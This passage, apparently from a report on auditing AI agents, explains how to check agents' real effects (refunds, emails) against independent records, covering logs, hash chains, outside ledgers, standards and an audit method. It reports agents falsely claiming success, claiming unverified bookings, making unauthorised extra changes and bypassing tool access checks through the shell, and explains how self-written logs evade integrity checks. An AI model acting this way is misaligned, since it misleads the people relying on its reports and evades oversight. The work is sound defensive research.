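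The commission found that the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier, but the light couldn't detect a stuck valve. After the accident, the NRC required reactor control rooms to show the valves' actual position. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

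A checker can sometimes observe a consequence of the effect instead. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), a verifier compares images from before and after a robot tries to turn off a faucet. If the water is still flowing, the task isn't finished, even if the robot sent the right command.

### When the reply is wrong

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways a tool's reply can fail to match its effect. A request can time out after the server has completed it. A change can take time to become visible. A compound action can succeed only in part and sometimes still return a success code. Another process can also change the data after the agent last read it.

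A timeout is particularly risky because an agent that treats it as a failure may repeat an action that worked. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that checks the outside system after an unclear reply and retries only if the change is missing. It also gives each request an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system detect and ignore repeats.

The experiment used a single model in a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% in the first task and from 76% to 20% in the second. Each percentage comes from only 25 runs, and the comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking. The paper calls the reduction significant in all six settings, but by its own figures two of them are just above the usual 5% threshold.

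The wrapped agent also scored 100% success on customer activation at that fault level, although a fifth of those runs had duplicates. The task calls for exactly one welcome message, but the paper's written success test covers only the customer's status and activation time. A check limited to the expected change can therefore miss extra changes.

### The checking procedure

The checker first identifies the system that records the effect. For a refund, this is the payment company's settlement record, which shows whether the customer's bank accepted the money or returned it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent created two calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status, although it had never verified the flight booking. It then told the user that the booking was complete. The agent had written both the calendar events and this claim,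 so their agreement was not independent evidence of a booking. Only the airline's system could show whether the booking existed.

The checker then reads that system directly, with read-only credentials that the agent doesn't use. A reading that goes through the agent's harness is still self-report. If the agent can edit the record, the checker also needs the system's history of who changed what.

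The reading has to come after a settling time, the period within which the effect should become visible. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that copies of a database can lag behind the original, so a check one second after a change may not find it. If the shop found, for example, that 99% of its past refunds settled within five working days, it could record that as its reason for waiting that long. Until then, a missing settlement means "not yet known". Mansoor and colleagues' verifier has a similar third answer, "unknown", for inconclusive readings.

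After the settling time, the checker compares the record with the expected state, which comes from the approval, not the agent's summary. For a refund, the order, amount, destination account and number of settlements should all match. Checking only that a record exists isn't enough, because an invoice entry can have the wrong amount or none.

Finally, the checker looks for changes beyond the intended one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks and compared every change they made with a list of authorised changes. In one kind of failure, an agent cancelled the meeting the user had named and then the whole recurring series. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change, or 4.1% when ambiguous requests were excluded. For those requests, the agent should have asked a question first, any change counted as unauthorised, and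 the goal could count as met automatically.

The shop could list every payment and every edit to customer records made through the agent's accounts that day and look for any that can't be traced to a request, since it can't compare its entire computer system before and after every refund.

### Two hundred refunds

Suppose the payment company acknowledged each of the shop's 200 large refunds over five months. After the settling time, a checker finds the following in the settlement records:

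| Settlements for the order | Refunds | What this implies | The agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 196 | The customer's bank accepted the money | Refunded, correctly |
| None | 3 | The shop still owes the customer | Refunded, wrongly |
| Two | 1 | The customer received double the amount | Refunded once, wrongly |

The agent's report would have omitted all four problems, even if it accurately repeated every acknowledgement. In the double refund, the agent's first request could have timed out after the payment company had issued the refund. The agent would then have sent a second request and received a refund number for that one. The log would contain an error followed by a success, which looks like an ordinary recovery.

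Comparing totals would also understate the problem. The records contain 198 settlements (196 plus two), so only two refunds would appear to be missing, when in fact three are missing and a fourth was paid twice. At the average of $900, the shop owes three customers a total of $2,700 and has overpaid another by $900.

The three unsettled refunds may need different fixes. One could have gone to a closed account, while the payment company could be holding another for review. If the shop resent the held refund, the customer could be paid twice. The shop should check a refund's status and cancel the original before issuing a replacement. To prevent duplicates, it could use the approval number as the idempotency key, so that the payment company would carry out at most one refund per approval.

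The 196 confirmed refunds aren't necessarily all authorised, since that depends on matching each one to an approval.

### What benchmarks find in the final state

Designers of agent benchmarks face the same problem and often ignore the agent's closing message when they score a run. In tau2-bench, the source of the customer-service conversations in Advani's study, a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task requires. AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated email, payment and shopping apps, runs tests on the changes in the apps' data. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can set up research software. A hidden program inspects the machine afterwards and reruns the experiment, requiring fresh output so that a file left over from an earlier attempt can't pass.

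AppWorld's agents also record their own verdict of success or failure in a database. Advani compared these verdicts with the test results and found that the agent had recorded a success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). The runs used old models such as GPT-4o, and the sample excluded two agent designs that record a success whenever they finish.

Newer agents controlling robots showed a similar pattern. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and OpenAI's Codex in 70.9%. The agents often already had evidence of the failure, since a fresh model that saw only the final images they had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In most cases, the agent had made the claim without looking again.

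*RUIBench* also tested whether it would help for the software to tell the agent which individual actions had failed. The share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Checking individual actions can also miss a failure, because a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave a cup in the wrong place.

Reading the final state can correct an agent's account, but how much it helps depends on the model. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), agents sometimes reported success when the change was missing and failure when it had happened. Verification helped a Qwen and a DeepSeek model but made no difference to a GPT model, which already reported its results more cautiously. In a small test with partly completed actions, verification raised the share of correct final claims by 52 percentage points across 27 pairs of runs.

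Having a language model read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the state. Advani tested whether five models could tell false claims of success from true ones in the customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. They tended to label claims as true when the closing message was confident.

An agent can reach the right final state while breaking the rules along the way. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the same benchmark. The shop therefore needs the refund criterion's indicator as well as its confirming feedback.

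### Signed receipts in the Verifiability-First Architecture

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes the Verifiability-First Architecture, in which every tool call produces evidence that others can check. A file sets out the agent's goals and limits. A wrapper around the tools forwards each call and receives the result. A separate service then signs a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the inputs and the returned data. Small monitoring programs and models, called audit agents, compare the receipts with the file. If something looks wrong, they can ask the agent to explain itself, and another component can pause the agent or block its tools.

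Gupta describes this as verifying the agent's external effects, but the receipt contains a hash of the tool's reply, so it is evidence only that the tool acknowledged the request. If the payment company returned a refund number and the customer's bank later rejected the money, the receipt would be genuine but the customer would not have the refund. The agent's explanation is also still self-report, even when it is signed.

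Gupta ran 150 test episodes with small models that could search, run code and edit files. The tests measured how quickly the system detected and stopped rule-breaking, how often it raised false alarms, and how often the agent's actions could be fully reconstructed from the receipts. The system detected rule-breaking in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 for a simpler log monitor, and the receipts were enough for a full reconstruction in 85% of episodes.

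Some of the reported results conflict. The text gives a false-alarm rate below 7% and about six seconds to stop a problem, while the results table gives 9% and 9.2 seconds. The text also gives a 12.4% improvement in detection time, but the improvement calculated from the table is 45%.

None of the reported measures compares a receipt with the later state of an outside system, so the tests don't show whether the design would catch a false or premature success message. The shop could fill this gap by waiting until the settling time has passed, then adding a second signed entry based on the payment company's settlement record.

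### Delayed effects

An agent can finish its session days before the effect is due. It may also ignore a clear sign that the work isn't finished. In a case study in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent gave its final answer while the page it was on still showed a "pending" status.

A long settling time also lets errors accumulate. The shop's agent issues about two large refunds per working day, so with a five-day wait, about ten refunds worth $9,000 could go wrong before the first failure appears. The shop could limit the total awaiting confirmation, or check for an earlier sign, such as whether the payment company has passed the refund to the bank. The earlier check would catch some faults sooner but wouldn't replace the final one.

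### Effects with no readable state

The recipient's mail server may confirm that an email arrived, and a read receipt may show that someone opened it, but no system records whether the person read and understood it.

*Verify by Doing* (2026) instructs its evaluator to limit its conclusion to the effect it observed, and not to treat a lack of access to the final state as proof of failure. For an ordinary email, the shop can therefore claim that the message arrived and leave open whether anyone read it.

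If the customer needs to read the email, as with a warning about a dangerous product, the shop can change the action so that it produces a result the shop can check. The email could ask the customer to confirm on a web page that they have stopped using the product. If the customer doesn't respond within two days, an employee calls them. A missing response wouldn't prove that the customer hadn't read the warning, but it would give the shop a reason to call.

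### Irreversible actions

Confirmation after an irreversible action can reveal the damage but not prevent it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively costly. Some systems reviewed in *POLAR* (2026) respond to a failure by running compensating actions in reverse order. Cancelling a hotel booking this way may work, but a customer who received a double refund might not send the money back.

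*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of files and settings before an agent changes or deletes them. Because this can't undo effects on outside systems, such as sent emails, the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions of that kind. The person approving the action needs something to inspect, such as the result of a trial run. If the shop had first run the command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1=1` on a copy of its database, the empty order table would have exposed the mistake.

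A trial run doesn't reveal conditions that exist only in the real system, such as a closed bank account. A staged commit can catch some of these because it prepares the real action and holds it for a last check. *Cordon* (2026) groups a task's local changes and pending outside effects so that one check can cover both before any irreversible step. *MemTX* (2026) blocks a refund call while the customer's eligibility is still a tentative entry in the agent's memory. But the agent can commit that entry itself, so the shop would also need to check eligibility in its own order system.

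The last check has to come immediately before the release, because the facts may have changed since the agent planned the action. It should also test the condition the action depends on. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a data snapshot whose version number changes both after a routine audit update and after a failed validation. Blocking every new version would stop the action in both cases, whereas checking whether the snapshot is still valid would stop it only after the failed validation.

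When an action affects many people, the shop can also carry it out in stages. To email 500 customers, it could send five messages, confirm that the right people received the right text, and then send the other 495.

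## Getting records the agent does not write

The shop's criteria use records written by a payment company, an authorization server and a gateway, not by the agent's harness. Agent software rarely provides comparable records. Dai and colleagues audited 16 frameworks for running agents, most of them for coding, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had logs that only allow new entries, but the framework wrote those logs itself, and the other 13 had no such logs.

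The audit covered OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Claude Code, whose source code isn't public. Language models read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company also found that no framework passed. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

### Gaps in ordinary records

SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send a single call, but its record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it 28 times with GPT-5.5, and 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two are unexplained.

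These records omitted rejected calls, although nobody had tampered with them and nothing in them indicated a gap. SWE-agent never ran those calls, so a criterion for completed actions might not need them. But a checker who wanted to know whether an agent had *tried* to do something forbidden would find no entry for a rejected attempt.

The size of the gap also depended on the model. Across five harnesses, the study found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. By this slightly stricter count, SWE-agent's record was misleading in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A firm that switches models could therefore get a less complete log without changing its logging software.

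### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

Firms often describe their logs as tamper-proof. The usual basis for this is a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before. Suppose the harness logs three refunds:

| Entry | Content | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 for order 77 | H1, from entry 1 |
| 2 | $620 for order 81 | H2, from entry 2 and H1 |
| 3 | $30 for order 90 | H3, from entry 3 and H2 |

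If someone later changes $620 to $260, a checker who recomputes H2 gets a different value from the stored one. But whoever controls the log can also replace H2 and H3 with values that fit the false entry, and the chain will look correct again.

Digital signatures make it harder to replace log entries undetected. The log's writer signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid replacement, but a harness that signs its own log can.

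An outside checkpoint limits what the harness can change. If the shop sends H3 to another organisation at 6 p.m., the harness can't rewrite the three entries that night without producing a chain that conflicts with the stored H3. It can still rewrite them before 6 p.m., so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for changes. A checkpoint also exposes a shortened log. In a short test, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) found that its signed chain caught edits to existing entries but not the deletion of the last ones, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain could hold the checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares such options and uses a blockchain for disputes between organisations.

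None of these methods detects an action that was never logged. If the agent issues a fourth refund and the harness doesn't log it, H3 is still correct, the signatures are still valid, and the checkpoint still matches.

Dai and colleagues showed this with aider, another coding harness. They gave it a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

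Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a four-level scale:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | The log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | A hash chain links the entries |
| 3 | Digital signatures let a third party verify the entries |

The scale measures how well a log resists later changes. Aider's 28 false records would reach level 2, or level 3 if they were signed, so a buyer still needs to ask who wrote a level 3 log.

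This protection adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A call to the model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. At the median delay, Aegis would add a total of about 17 seconds a month to the shop's 2,000 refunds.

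The paper's breakdown of the 8.3 milliseconds doesn't list signing, but signing probably adds little. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks together took only about 0.17 milliseconds per request, most of it spent verifying signatures.

### Looking for signs of a false record

Even a careful reader may not notice that a record is false. Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses twice on each of 14 short programming tasks. They copied 115 of the resulting records and changed each copy once, by removing an entry, rewriting one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding one for something that never happened. A strong model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one no more often than chance.

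Three models and 20 people then read the records one at a time and judged whether someone had altered them. Three people read each record, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records. If one record in ten were false, it would flag about 46 of every 100, and only eight or nine of those flags would be correct. Sonnet would flag nine or ten, about half of them correctly, and would miss half of the false records.

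Missing entries were particularly hard to notice. The researchers also asked two models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek did worse, rejecting 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The records still helped the three models identify the underlying software fault, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs with the record and at most 17% with only the finished code. But the models overestimated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A firm therefore can't rely on the reader, human or model, to work out which parts of a record to trust.

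### Comparing two records in both directions

A second record makes the comparison mechanical. Suppose the shop's checker compares the payment company's ledger with the agent's log for one day, after allowing time for refunds to settle:

| Order | Payment company's ledger | Agent's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | $620 | $620 | The records agree |
| 90 | $540 | $450 | The log has the wrong amount |
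| 93 | $700 | No entry | The log left out a refund, or an employee issued it |
| 97 | No entry | $700 | The refund never happened |

The checker first looks in the log for each ledger entry and finds that the refund on order 93 is missing. The checker then looks in the ledger for each log entry and finds that the refund on order 97 is missing. Either search finds the wrong amount on order 90. A checker who did only the first search would miss order 97, where the agent recorded a refund that no customer received.

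Each mismatch needs an explanation. Orders 93 and 97 have the same amount, so the log may have the wrong order number for a single refund. The approval number could show whether it does. If an employee issued the refund on order 93, it doesn't belong in the agent's log.

The comparison has to include the details of each action as well as its type. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes an agent that reported searching records for Montreal when its request had specified Ashburn. A check that only confirmed that a search took place would have missed the mismatch.

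### How well an outside ledger works

Dai and colleagues built a separate logging system for coding agents that records activity at two points a harness can't bypass. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. Another program, on the computer where the agent worked, logged every process that started, its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), and every file that changed. They call the combined log a ledger.

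Two programs compared the ledger with the harness's record. One looked for ledger messages missing from the record, and the other looked for messages in the record that were not in the ledger. In the test with aider's false records, the programs found all 14 omissions and all 14 invented statements. The next tests used new records, each read on its own, as an auditor would have to read it.

| Records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | All alterations found | Clean records flagged |
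|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, mostly with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are more convincing because the researchers fixed the rules before those records existed. In the DeepSeek test, they added more exemptions after seeing the records, to cover text that a harness legitimately doesn't send to the model, such as a final tool result. Without these additions, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. A firm that installs a second writer should expect to spend a similar period sorting harmless differences from ones that matter.

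The last column counts only flags for invented or rewritten messages. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, but for tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from other runs, and the program flagged all 199.

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add 100 false entries that would pass. All 65 entries with new text failed. The other 35 repeated something the agent had said, and all of them passed because the program only checked that the ledger contained the sentence. A revised version, which let each ledger entry support only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The shop's checker needs the same rule for refunds, or two log entries could match a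 single payment.

A harness could also give the model false information, which would then enter the ledger as part of an ordinary message. In 14 runs, the researchers modified a harness to change failed tests to passes before the results reached the model or the record. A test failed in 11 of these runs, and the proxy's log contained the false result each time. Checking the test program's exit code caught all 11 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

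The ledger's value comes from the automatic comparison. The models reading the record were no better at identifying the fault when they also received the ledger. Much of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and a ledger can prove that an agent said something but not that it was true.

The proxy added just over a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, and the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much. All the tests involved coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and a program inserted the alterations. For refunds, the shop needs a record from another source.

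### Where to put the second writer

A firm can record an agent's actions at several points, and each has different blind spots.

| Place | What it records | How an action can bypass it | Who could alter the record | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Every prompt and reply, including tool calls that the harness later blocks | The harness uses another connection, or a script acts without the model | Whoever runs the proxy | High, because it holds whole conversations and documents |
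| Tool gateway | The arguments and result of each call, and any calls it blocks | The agent reaches the service by another route | The team that runs the gateway | Moderate, depending on the fields it keeps |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed and network connections | The action takes place on another computer | The computer's administrators | Moderate to high, because commands can contain passwords or personal data |
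| Destination service | The action as the service carried it out | The agent uses a different service | The service's operator, or an agent with permission to edit | Low, because the service already holds the data |
| Attested hardware | Which program was running | The action takes place in software outside the protected area | Someone who breaks the chip's protection, or its manufacturer | Low, because the proof can consist of hashes |

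A record kept at the model interface is complete only if the harness has no other way to reach a model. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit led to the proxy. The firm that runs the proxy could still rewrite its log, so they also asked the model's provider for its copies of the calls. For three harnesses, all 708 copies matched the log exactly. For the other two, the provider returned only 426 of 584, so a firm can't assume that a provider will have every call.

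A tool gateway observes less activity, but it can record exactly the fields a criterion needs. However, the agent may bypass it. Li and colleagues found that coding agents' access checks sit in individual tools, so an agent could use a shell command to write a file that its file tool had blocked. The shop can prevent such bypasses for refunds by giving the payment company's credentials to the gateway and not to the agent. For shell commands, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a recording wrapper placed in front of each program. The agent can't tell the wrapper from the real program and has no permission to write to the wrapper's log folder.

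The operating system can record such commands whichever tool started them, but it often can't interpret them. For example, it may record that a program contacted the payment company but not the amount, because the connection is encrypted.

The destination service's records are the best evidence of what happened, since every action has to reach the service somehow. They may not show who was responsible, though. In an example from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account. The shop can avoid this doubt by giving its agent an account that nobody else uses.

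Attested hardware is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, even from the computer's administrators. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how to check remotely which program is running. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

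This is limited evidence about actions because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, the hardware will run whatever code it receives. If SWE-agent ran there, the report would confirm that it was the genuine program, but its log would still lack the rejected calls. Protecting the gateway's logging program this way would make more sense, since the shop's own administrators couldn't then change it unnoticed. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes going further by certifying whether an agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its job. Running the model itself in such hardware is harder, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls it a significant engineering challenge.

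Recording more also creates more data to protect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can contain personal data, the model's reasoning and details of access permissions, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. For example, a gateway can store an attachment's hash instead of the attachment. Hashing doesn't hide short values such as phone numbers, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. *NovaFabric* (2026) removes secrets from a record before sharing it with an auditor and adds a signed statement about the removal.

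For the shop's refund criterion, the payment company's ledger and the gateway's log are enough to compare requests with payments, and neither needs to include the customer's conversation. A proxy at the model interface may be worth the loss of privacy during a trial period, when the shop still needs to learn what its agent attempts.

### What law and standards require

Rules on agents' logs say a good deal about recording and protecting events, but very little about who has to write the record.

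| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Who must write the record |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft; in its current stage since 28 August | Not mentioned in the public summary |
| prEN 18229-1 | European draft; under approval on 29 September | Unclear |
| IETF draft on agent identity | First working-group draft, published in September | An authorization server for permissions; no independent writer named for actions |

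In July 2026, the EU changed the starting dates for the automatic recording rule in Article 12 of its AI Act. The earlier date applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and the later date applies to products under Annex I. A log written by the harness could meet the requirement. The shop's refund agent may not have to comply, because the duty depends on how a firm uses the system.

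According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), two technical standards are meant to support the article. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers logging capabilities, requirements and a model for the information in a log. ISO's website has described it as "under publication", but the project record that Zhao cites puts it at the final-draft stage. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to European standards bodies for comment in May. Zhao couldn't read either text, so it is unclear whether they call for an independent writer.

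The third draft comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Zhao reports that it requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One field is the action the agent requested, but the minimum doesn't include details such as an email's recipient. A shop could therefore meet the minimum with a log that included a refund request but not the amount. The draft is stricter about approvals, because a click in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if it corresponds to a grant from the authorization server. As a work in progress, the draft creates no legal duty.

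Other guidance also does not require a second writer for the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns logging to the agent's developers, the firms that deploy it and whoever coordinates several agents, all of whom may be parties to a later dispute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

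Zhao proposes guidance under which each firm would name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. Until a rule requires this, buyers have to arrange it themselves. Zhao suggests asking a vendor who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. The shop should ask its payment company the same questions before the agent issues its first refund, because the shop can't settle a dispute with a ledger that the company won't share.

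## Deciding whether the criterion was met

A checker can judge a single refund by comparing its entry in the payment company's ledger with its approval in the authorization server's log. But firms often make claims about everything an agent does, such as "a person approves every external email", and one properly approved email doesn't prove such a claim. Zhao proposes a method for checking these claims, in which most of the work is done before anyone reads a log.

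### Fixing the claim first

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a decision rule that turns those records into a verdict. The checker must also be able to obtain the records. The firm's statement about external emails doesn't specify any of this, so Zhao rewrites it:

| Element | The email claim |
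|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before an email with an attachment leaves the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
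| Decision rule | The gateway's log, if complete, shows which emails went out, and each one needs a matching grant in the server's log |

The new claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer may have expected more from "every external email", so Zhao advises firms to write a claim in this form before publishing it.

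The claim has to be written before anyone reads the records, because someone who has read them can adjust the claim to fit. In Zhao's example, the agent sent one email without a grant, after a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. If the firm had found this email before writing the rule, it could have decided that a click counts as approval, or that the period ended the day before the email was sent. Zhao takes this precaution from assurance work, where practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained before they accept a job.

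### The three verdicts

The decision rule can return one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each action complied.
- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one of those actions broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
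- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the checker names the record that would have settled the question.

An undecidable claim differs from a rule that is "inconclusive" on an unfinished trace, because waiting for more events won't recover a lost log. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats each fact in a log as true, false or unknown, and similarly separates facts about the future from facts that a particular log doesn't record.

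### One claim in five states

Zhao applies the method to five sets of evidence. The records are invented for teaching, and no agent produced them.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration and nothing else | March claim undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: all three logs agree, and the server's log contains the user's approval | This email complied |
| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
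| D | Email tx-31: no grant number, and the server's log for that hour is missing | This email is undecidable |
| E | A valid signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In State A, the configuration includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside law firm. The firm using the agent should probably restrict this, but the broad permission doesn't show what the agent sent in March.

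In State B, the approved grant lists the same recipient and attachment hash as the gateway's delivery entry, so tx-19 complied. The checker still has to look at the rest of March.

In State C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows that the chat window recorded a confirmation under the user's account, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. That one email contradicts the March claim. These records don't establish whether the user meant to send it.

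This verdict also depends on the server's log being complete. P-7 accepts a grant approved at any time before sending, if it is still valid. If the hour missing in State D had fallen within that period, the grant for tx-23 could have been approved during that hour, and tx-23 would have been undecidable too.

In State D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log during a storage migration. The grant for tx-31 may have existed, so Zhao considers it an error to report a violation. The checker reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

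In State E, the agent's signed log passes every integrity check but lacks the fourth email, and the server has no grant for it. The email broke P-7 if the agent sent it, but falls outside the claim if a person sent it from the same account. The gateway could settle this in future by recording which program sent each message.

Zhao has not tested the method. Researchers could do so by taking complete records that contain known violations, then deleting fields or whole logs. They would count the correct verdicts, including correct answers of "undecidable", and the false accusations, and time each check.

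### Two histories with the same records

The undecidable verdicts above don't come from a lack of effort by the checker. Zhao's example of an omitted email that leaves the agent's log unchanged is one case of a general proof:

1. A decision rule reads only the records, so it must return the same verdict whenever the records are the same.
2. Suppose two possible histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other.
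3. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true.
4. A sound rule never returns either verdict wrongly, so it has to return "undecidable" in both.

A better model or a more careful auditor can't get around this without another record.

The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never log an action the agent didn't take. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter those records. Finally, it assumes that any approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

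Any of these can fail in practice. An agent's log could list a refund that never happened. An agent with access to a manager's browser could click "approve" on the authorization server's own page, and the server would record the manager's name. Such failures add possible histories behind a given set of records and rule none out, so an undecidable claim stays undecidable, but the other two verdicts become less secure. For tx-23, the gateway shows a delivery from an account that a person might also use, and only the agent's own log ties the email to the agent. An agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but a software fault could still produce a false entry.

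### Three conditions for support

Zhao derives three conditions from the proof. If a claim fails any of them, no sound rule can support it.

The first requirement is an independent record of every email that leaves the firm. The agent's log alone can't provide this, but the gateway's log can if all outgoing email has to pass through the gateway.

The independent record of the approval also has to include every detail that the policy requires a person to approve, which for P-7 means the recipient and the attachment's hash. If the server recorded only that a user approved "an email" at 10:02, the entry would be the same whether the user had agreed to send the summary to the law firm or a different file to someone else. A detailed approval in the agent's own log isn't enough, because it is self-report.

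Finally, the checker has to test whether the log is complete separately from whether it has been altered, because signatures, hash chains and checkpoints can't reveal an email that the agent never logged.

Numbering log entries can reveal missing ones if an independent writer assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witnesses at five points, including model calls and tool calls. Each witness numbers the actions on its channel in order, so a checker that receives entries 1, 2 and 4 can tell that entry 3 is missing. A harness that numbered its own log could omit an email and give its number to the next entry, leaving no gap. An action on a channel without a witness wouldn't leave a gap either.

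Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee support. The checker still has to compare every email with its grant, and someone has to establish that nothing can bypass the gateway.

### One exception is enough

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The gateway's entry for tx-23, the agent's own entry and a complete log of grants are enough to contradict the March claim, even if all the other emails complied or the firm has lost its records of them.

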